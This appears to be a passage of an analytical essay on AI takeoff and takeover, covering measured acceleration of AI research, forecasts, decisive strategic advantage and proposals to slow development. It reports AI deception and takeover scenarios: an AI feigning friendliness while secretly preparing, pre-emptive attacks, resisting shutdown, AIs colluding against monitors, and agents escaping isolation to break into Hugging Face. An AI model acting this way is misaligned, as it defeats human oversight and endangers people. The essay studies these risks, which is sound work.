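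According to Epoch, the best score on its index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the average of 15 since April 2024, when growth became almost twice as fast as before. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Fifteen points a year is then one doubling every four months, so the two measures agree. They aren't fully independent, because both rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark.

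On this index, public models have improved quickly and steadily over the past two years, with no further acceleration. But whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree means the same increase in temperature. Relabeling scores of 130, 140 and 150 as 1, 2 and 4 would keep the models in the same order but make their progress appear to accelerate. He concludes that claims like "improving exponentially" need a kind of scale that nobody has.

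### What the companies report

Measurements of AI research avoid part of that problem, since they concern the work that would drive a takeoff. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, which Chan and colleagues describe as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The share was less than 1 percent in February, and the pace of that increase is more striking than the current level. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share doesn't measure how much faster research is going. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast.

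Anthropic has also set itself a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to check.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, though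 anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

On these figures, Anthropic's threshold is very close. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. AI alone would make it 2.6 times as fast at the top of METR's range and 1.24 times at the bottom, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right in August. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

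Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the speed-up was hard to measure exactly. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real progress. It also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal growth would look like an acceleration.

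In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its wording. Both figures could still be right, because research as a whole would go twice as fast if AI made about 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

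OpenAI publishes more detail about individual tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, the company estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own:

| Work the agents attempted | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But their success rate varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still had trouble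 with research judgement and planning experiments.

Naam sees a slower trend in the same kind of data. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of only about 16 minutes and Google's only about 9 minutes. Predictions based on the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The people who worked on the code for METR were often new to it, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold adjustment would leave a three- or fourfold gap. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only 20 months. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

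The choice of success rate matters a great deal. A company that can easily check results can use an agent that fails half the time, by running it again. An experiment on a real surface, with an instrument that takes hours to cool, is much harder to repeat, so Naam's 80 percent is probably the better guide for nanotechnology.

### Steady growth or the start of an explosion

People who see an explosion starting look at unreleased models, which people who see steady growth mostly leave out. METR's figure includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate did not change. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

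Companies have also been spending more on computers and staff, so faster progress doesn't have to come from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is an important input but not the only one.

A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their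 total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more and more of it. Measures of the world's best AI can speed up in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

Even if AI alone doubled the pace of research, an explosion would not have to follow, because the pace could then stay at that level. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement has to raise the pace again. Tadepalli says that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, focuses on directly measuring how strongly research responds to better AI. In his description, this approach takes fewer assumptions than his own model but makes less use of historical data. No company has yet published enough to make these measurements well.

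The best evidence would be a pace that keeps rising while computers and staff stay the same. Companies are unlikely to stop buying computers for the sake of an experiment, so outsiders will probably have to watch the pace itself, and this takes patience. Suppose an index that used to gain 15 points a year now gains 30. On the steady reading, it goes on gaining 30. If the loop is feeding itself, the pace might double again every year. The two readings then predict these gains:

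| Time from now | Steady pace | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 points | 18 points |
| 12 months | 30 points | 43 points |
| 18 months | 45 points | 79 points |

A three-point difference is too small to trust because the present rate is so uncertain, but a 13-point difference would be easy to notice, at least for someone with access to the unreleased models.

The cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability could give an earlier sign of an explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Companies already know their own costs and could publish them long before anyone could see a bend in the capability index.

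### Current forecasts

METR's report quickly changed some forecasters' minds. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over all of AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4 percent chance. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The table compares the AI Futures Project's new forecasts with those of Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

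| Who and when | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can take over all AI research | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
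| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same as above | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

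Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between forecasts. AI Futures' white-collar milestone and the Forecasting Research Institute's question describe nearly the same ability, but their dates are about twenty years apart. The institute's survey came before METR's report, and forecasters of every kind have been moving their dates earlier, so its next survey may well give an earlier date too. But a median that moves three years because of one heavily redacted report isn't very stable. Mowshowitz, who thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, complains that the people now changing their forecasts should have done so months ago, because the companies were already describing the same acceleration.

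## Whether a lead in technology gives control of the world

Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as some forecasters now expect. The company would lead the world in an important technology but would not yet control anything outside its own buildings. Step 6 of the argument is that the company or the machine could turn this lead into power over everyone else.

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, has to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology gives that advantage depends on the period, according to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, because a technology that was enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A government with enough nuclear missiles can destroy most of the world's cities, but it can't make the survivors obey, and it probably wouldn't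 survive the retaliation.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The agency could be a dictator, a machine or a democratic world republic. Bostrom argues that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, and that surveillance and mind control might then make their position permanent. If he is right, a leader who acted in time could turn even a short lead into permanent control.

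### Bostrom's case

Bostrom makes the full case in his book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A fast takeoff would make such a lead matter more, because the leading project could go from ordinary ability to superintelligence before the next one had got far. The size of the lead would also depend on how quickly ideas spread and on whether a government seized the leader's gains.

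The reading group's next set of notes, *Superintelligence 8*, describes four phases in Bostrom's takeover scenario. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. Third, it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the people who could oppose it. By then it has some or all of six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money.

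Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A machine that much better at planning and inventing could probably take over the world, but this level is hard to reach. The main dispute is therefore about whether any machine would get that far ahead while everyone else still had time to respond.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, along with weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". In a takeover, these would let the machine move from secret preparation to open action without a large human workforce and before anyone could organise a defence.

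To turn a technological lead into control of the world, the leader has to stay ahead long enough, keep others from copying its work, turn its designs into a working force, overcome its opponents' defences, and be willing to attack. If each of these five conditions had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. They aren't independent, though, because a very fast takeoff would make most of them easier to meet.

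### Drexler's two pictures

In 1986 Drexler wrote that a state with the first assemblers "could rapidly create a decisive military force". Machines that copied themselves could become abundant within days and make existing weapons out of better materials. Engineers could also design new weapons in advance, ready to build as soon as the first assembler worked. This last point relies on his view that designers can calculate how molecular parts will behave, so it is weaker if the designs need a lot of testing.

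Drexler also thought these technologies would be more useful than nuclear weapons for ruling people, because tiny machines and AI systems could spy on a country, infiltrate it and govern it, while a bomb can only destroy. A state that had them would no longer need its people as workers or taxpayers. He feared that an oppressive state might then kill its own citizens, and concluded that such a state must not be the first to make the breakthrough.

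Even then, he described an automated engineering system made up of many separate programs rather than one machine. Many people would write the programs, which would run on many machines and sell services to one another. Such a system would be hard for any group to seize. By 2018, Drexler pictured AI in general this way, with agents as just some of the products. People would still make the important decisions, because strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to choose between options that AI has prepared. He also expected humans to understand how to avoid the attention of intelligence agencies sooner than AI systems would.

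Drexler's later view is a good argument that advanced AI doesn't have to be a single agent. It gives less reason to think that nobody will build such agents, and companies have since built many because customers want them. His point about strategy also assumes a slow contest. If weapons changed every week, a government that stopped to compare its options might lose to one that let its AI decide.

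### What a four-month lead is worth

According to Epoch AI, the best closed models have led the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on Epoch's capabilities index. The index usually rises about 15 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take more than six months, so the four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking and related abilities.

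These figures compare released models. A company's best unreleased model may be well ahead of anything outsiders can test, which would make the lag longer. But the leader's closest rival is usually another company with closed models, and it may be only weeks behind.

Suppose two projects follow the same path four months apart, and at some point on that path research speeds up to ten times today's pace. When the second project reaches that point, the first has already been working at the higher speed for four months, so it is ahead by

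4 × 10 = 40 months

of progress at today's pace. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling with every four months of such progress, that is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. The gap lasts while both projects work at the higher speed and closes once the leader runs into a limit. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore be enormous for a while during an intelligence explosion.

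Physical work greatly reduces the overall speedup from AI. The next table uses Amdahl's law to show the speedup if AI does part of the work ten times faster and the rest continues at its present speed.

| Share of the work that stays at today's speed | Overall pace | Progress in four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times today's | 40 months |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 21 months |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 9 months |
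| 90% | 1.1 times | 4.4 months |

In the earlier thirty-year example, laboratory work made up 40 percent of the effort to develop nanotechnology, so the leader would gain only about nine months. Even if the leader did the laboratory work 32 times faster, it would take four and a half months, slightly longer than a four-month lead in AI. That lead is enough to get nanotechnology first only if experiments can go much faster still, or if the leader has already finished most of them.

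### Keeping the lead and using it

A trained AI model is a file, and someone who steals it gets the result of a very expensive training run. In the discussion below Grace's summary, a commenter, Larks, asked why a government closely watching the leading project couldn't run the leader's code. Another, DanielFilan, replied that the code might not suit the government's computers, and that people might take a while to admit their own approach was losing. A thief would also need enough computers to run the model on a useful scale.

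Stealing an assembler could be even more rewarding, because one working assembler could build more. Drexler thought preventing theft would be harder than preventing accidents, since thieves are intelligent. He suggested making limited, safe assemblers widely available, so fewer people would have a reason to steal one or develop their own.

Bostrom thought that governments could easily watch very large projects but might miss a small one that had been secret from the start. Today's leading AI projects are very large. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Governments therefore know which companies to watch, though they may not know what those companies have discovered.

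The leader would also need time to build things. A robot industry that doubles once a year grows by only about 26 percent in four months, which is too little for conquest. Molecular factories that doubled once a week would multiply about 130,000 times in that time, if they had enough energy and raw material. Nanotechnology matters so much to step 6 mainly because, without it, a brief lead in design would probably end before the leader had built much.

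Drexler expected attack to be easier than defence at first, because a dangerous replicator would be much simpler than a system for stopping it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Chan and colleagues similarly compare viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture and give to each patient. They are less worried about hacking, where attack and defence are both mostly software and could speed up together.

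Anyone who wanted to rule the world would still have to deal with the nuclear powers, which have about 12,000 warheads between them. An attack that disabled 99 percent of those would leave 120. An AI might not mind if cities were destroyed, but it would need power stations and chip factories until it had built its own.

### The American bomb and the Spanish conquests

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not gain control of the world, and Soviet forces were still able to block the roads into West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. One of Grace's commenters, JoshuaFox, thought that it might still have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities early and kept replacing its bombs. Another, Lumifer, answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large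 part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

The monopoly was also shorter than the Americans expected. In 1948 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

This is good evidence that a technological lead doesn't automatically bring domination, even when it lasts for years. But the American lead could not multiply itself, because each bomb required plutonium from huge factories, whereas a molecular factory might produce other factories within days. American leaders also had to answer to voters who had just fought a world war, which a machine would not have to do.

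The Spanish conquests in the Americas seem to show that a lead in technology can give control, and JoshuaFox offered them as examples of decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler with 168 men. Other commenters objected that the Spaniards had help. Smallpox killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés at the siege of the capital.

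Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. A takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one of them and ends up in charge. This is a strong reply because it means an AI wouldn't have to defeat all of humanity.

The Spaniards' advantage did not let them conquer everyone. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and remained independent until the 1880s. Governments have also been watching AI companies for years, whereas the Aztecs had never heard of Spain before its ships arrived. Conquest by a small group is possible, but the clearest examples involve disease, surprise and opponents who had no time to copy the attackers' weapons.

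### One project against the world

New technologies usually spread. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology normally sells or leases it, because it is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps the technology to itself, the rest of the world usually overtakes it by doing much more research. Even in wartime, he expected allies to share technology until only a handful of competing factions remained.

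Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. It would then match a $10 trillion economy, roughly an eighth of world output in 2014. A thousandfold gain would still have left it smaller than the world's armed forces. He considered such jumps unlikely but accepted that a rapid and surprising one could produce a decisive advantage.

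These numbers are less reassuring now that AI companies have grown so much. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to match $10 trillion. Christiano's objection still applies to a leader with several large competitors, because those competitors would be growing too.

Another commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world, since defeating its armies or stealing from it would be enough. Christiano thought governments were more likely to take a rich company's assets by force than the other way round. That is reasonable while the government's soldiers and police are stronger than anything the company has, but an intelligence explosion might make the company stronger.

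Robin Hanson questions where a large lead would come from. He had already argued that leaks keep competing projects close together. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered far more. No single project is likely to get them all right first. Automated research might weaken this argument, because one company could run millions of AI researchers and find many of the details without outside help.

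Grace adds that AI could become far more capable than humanity without giving any one group an advantage. If a company sells its AI to thousands of customers, the copies work for different people with different aims, so no one can use their combined ability for conquest.

### Sabotage by rivals

A government that thinks its rival might gain control of the world has a strong reason to act first. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance of this and considers the result a hundred times as bad as the retaliation it would face for sabotaging the rival's project. The expected harm from waiting is then 20 times the harm from retaliation. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could drive countries to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

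Some writers on security hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. A country would not try to dominate the world with AI, because it would expect others to steal from its projects, hack them or even bomb its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear retaliation works even after an attack, because submarines survive it, but sabotage has to happen before the leading country is too strong to stop.

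Sabotage requires a rival to notice the project in time. A software explosion could happen on computers that a company already owns, with little to see from outside. A nanotechnology laboratory might be even less conspicuous, since it could be much smaller than a data centre. Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent, particularly if a government attacks because of a false alarm. A leader therefore has good reason to expect interference, but it might not work.

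### Willingness to attack

People with a decisive advantage might decide not to use it. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely to use one than a human group. Larks gave the example of a gamble with a 50 percent chance of ruling the world and a 50 percent chance of destruction, which a human government would probably refuse. Suppose a machine's only goal is to control as many resources as possible, and winning would give it a thousand times what it has now. On average, the gamble gives it

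½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0 = 500

times its present resources, so it would accept. The example only shows what follows from a goal of that kind. Nobody knows whether trained AI systems will have one.

An AI might also attack before it has a decisive advantage. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, considers several AIs that each fear being overtaken by another. Suppose one of them has a 10 percent chance of success now and would have a 40 percent chance after a year of preparation, but there is an 80 percent chance that another AI will act first and make its success impossible. Waiting then gives it only a 0.2 × 40 = 8 percent chance, so it acts now even though it will probably fail.

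A failed attempt to take over the world could still be terrible. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to threaten human society with a catastrophe, which he defines as serious worldwide harm with at least ten million deaths. An AI, or a person with an obedient AI, would need a much smaller lead to gain this power than to rule the world.

### Power without nanotechnology

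Sotala also argues that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent in every field. A few crucial abilities might be enough, and the three he examines don't require an assembler: manipulating people, attacking computer systems and using biological weapons. Chan and colleagues mention that someone with secret access to advanced AI could also threaten institutions by persuading key decision-makers, which doesn't require an assembler either.

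In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is worrying evidence about control, but governing would take far more than access to other people's computers. An AI would need power lines repaired and chip factories staffed, and for now people do that work. Without robots of its own, it would have to pay, persuade or threaten them.

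An AI could eventually use ordinary industry to end this dependence on human workers. If it managed enough automated factories, mines and power stations, it could keep itself running, though building them might take many years. Nanotechnology would mostly save time, since it could replace the same workers in weeks. Predictions of a sudden takeover therefore depend on nanotechnology, or something equally fast, much more than predictions of a slow one do.

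The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to a more basic assumption, that great intelligence brings great power. In a passage quoted in the notes on Bostrom's abilities, he points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison.

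One answer is that humans became powerful by accumulating knowledge over generations, and that intelligence helped mainly by making this possible. On this view, AI looks more dangerous than Davis's comparison suggests, because computers can copy what they have learned exactly and share it at once. It also follows that an isolated genius, human or machine, would struggle to do much without other people's knowledge and equipment.

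### Losing control gradually

Humans could also lose control without a takeover. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI because it does the work well and saves money. Eventually AI makes all the decisions, and people who consider this risky find that too much depends on AI for them to stop using it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can meet these needs more cheaply, institutions are under less pressure to serve people, and each institution can make the others less responsive to people too. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason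 to listen to voters who want to restrict those companies.

Drexler saw part of this in 1986, when he warned that states might no longer need people. He was mainly concerned about oppressive states, whereas the gradual version can happen through competition alone, without bad intentions, a long lead, secrecy or an attack.

A serious reply is that people would still own property and have votes, so they could share the wealth that AI produced, and they would have years to notice and change course if they disliked the result. This depends on courts, police and elections continuing to work for people whose labour nobody needs. Countries that live on oil revenue offer mixed evidence. Norway has remained a democracy that shares its oil wealth, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Several governments elsewhere have used oil money to avoid answering to their citizens.

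### Machines or their owners

"AI takes over the world" can mean that a machine controls people against their will, or that a few people use an obedient machine to control everyone else. Bostrom distinguishes between the people who work on a project and those who control it, and the second group might be very small. A dictator has always needed soldiers and officials willing to carry out his orders. Chan and colleagues point out that automating state functions could reduce the human support someone needs to seize or keep power.

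Human owners already have motives that people understand, such as money, fear of rivals and a wish to stay in office. An AI would need goals that conflict with its owners' wishes and a way to act on those goals. According to Sotala, the owners might free the AI themselves because they want to make more money, trust it or are desperate.

The two can also become indistinguishable. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no manager dares to ignore it. If the AI then recommended moves that made the company too powerful for anyone to stop, outsiders might be unable to tell whose plan it was.

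Precautions against a takeover by an AI may not prevent a takeover by its owner, and vice versa. Monitoring an AI for disobedience doesn't stop an owner from using an obedient AI to seize power. Dividing advanced AI among several companies makes it harder for one owner to dominate the others, but it helps much less if the companies' AI systems can cooperate in secret.

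## Whether human limits make humans unfit to rule

Most people who worry about losing control to a machine, or to its owner, take it for granted that this would be bad. A few writers disagree. They think human minds are slow, short-sighted and still adapted to life in small groups, and that people should hand over control to something better. Step 7 includes this idea, which combines three claims:

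- Humans will be unable to rule minds much faster than their own.
- Humans would rule worse than machines.
- Machines therefore ought to rule.

Each claim could be true while the next is false. Hostages can't overrule a gunman, but that doesn't make him a better judge of how they should live. A neighbour may be much better with money than you and still have no right to run your bank account.

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 newspaper letter, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would evolve as animals had, with human choices replacing natural selection, until they held "the real supremacy over the world". Butler was then an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later became a novelist. He expected people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people. He thought they would probably be better off that way, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them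 and would treat them kindly. Yet he did not conclude that humans should let machines rule, and he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He argued that if readers thought this was impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun.

Butler was at least half joking, but his position is consistent. Someone can expect machines to rule kindly and still refuse to be ruled by them. His reason for expecting kindness is weaker, because it holds only while machines can't build and repair themselves. He thought the day when they could was very remote, but a self-copying robot industry or an assembler would bring it about.

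### Slow rulers and fast subjects

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up Butler's prediction in a 1951 lecture. He expected thinking machines to overtake people soon after the first ones appeared, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he mentioned that people might keep machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments.

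In *Novacene* (2019), the British scientist James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis, guessed that electronic minds would think about ten thousand times faster than people. He thought people were faster than plants by about the same factor, so for such a mind, watching a person would be like watching a garden grow. Lovelock wasn't worried, because he argued that the machines would want living things to keep the planet cool enough for both. But that is mainly a reason for the machines to keep forests and algae, and it gives them no reason to let people decide anything.

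At Lovelock's ratio, a one-minute question would seem to a machine to last a week. The earlier estimate for a fast model of 2026 was sixty times human speed. At that speed, the question would seem to last an hour, and the month between two board meetings would seem to last five years.

People already direct others who work faster or know more than they do. Voters choose a government every few years and leave it to make thousands of decisions in between. Judges rule on disputes over surgery and bridge design without being able to do either. Company boards meet a few times a year to supervise managers who know far more about the business.

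People supervise fast machines in a similar way. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, partly because of automated trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Nobody could have made that decision in time, but people had written the rule in advance. The trading firm Knight Capital had no such rule in August 2012, when faulty software lost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while staff looked for the problem.

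The counter-reply is that voters, judges and boards direct other humans, whom people can check and replace. A dishonest manager wants money, fears prison and needs colleagues to cooperate. Laws and contracts work because lawmakers understand these motives, and a machine might have none of them.

A machine's decisions also get harder to check as it makes them faster. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions a day and people check 100 of them at random. If 1 percent of the decisions are harmful, the checkers have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, their chance falls to 1 percent, although the machine still makes 100 harmful decisions a day.

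Other machines could check all million decisions. If one checker catches 90 percent of the harmful decisions, and a second, independent checker catches 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent get through. But a second checker with the same blind spots as the first may catch nothing new. Machines might also help each other, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

People can replace a machine only if they can turn it off. In September 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to certify that the company could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for why this may be difficult. Even without malice or consciousness, a system that pursues a goal has a reason to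 prevent people from turning it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. People may also hesitate to turn off a machine that runs their power grid.

A machine's speed alone doesn't make humans unable to rule. They could probably govern a much faster machine if they could check it with tools they trusted and switch it off without disaster. Nobody has shown that either condition would hold for a superintelligence.

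### Buying time

Another response to the difference in speed is to slow the machines' development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions trying to deal with AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered this a strength. The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could all sign.

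Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for slowing down now. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone how to control powerful ones. With today's models, he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each AI company with the same access as employees.
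2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Because laws take time to pass, Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a powerful new model, a company could not use it to help develop the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

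The wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip around the research loop takes. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. If each generation made research 1.5 times as productive, six generations would make it 11 times as productive, and 26 would make it about 38,000 times as productive. Shorter generations would probably bring smaller improvements, so the real difference would be less extreme.

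Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence instead. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell which models will become dangerous, so official approval might only make risky work look safe.

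Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic means it. He points out that the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests a fair test, which is to write the strong law that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

The Trump administration objects to slowing down at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protection against theft (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude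 update* (2026)).

This answers Bessent but makes Amodei's third step harder. A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but China would have less reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which condemned the September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

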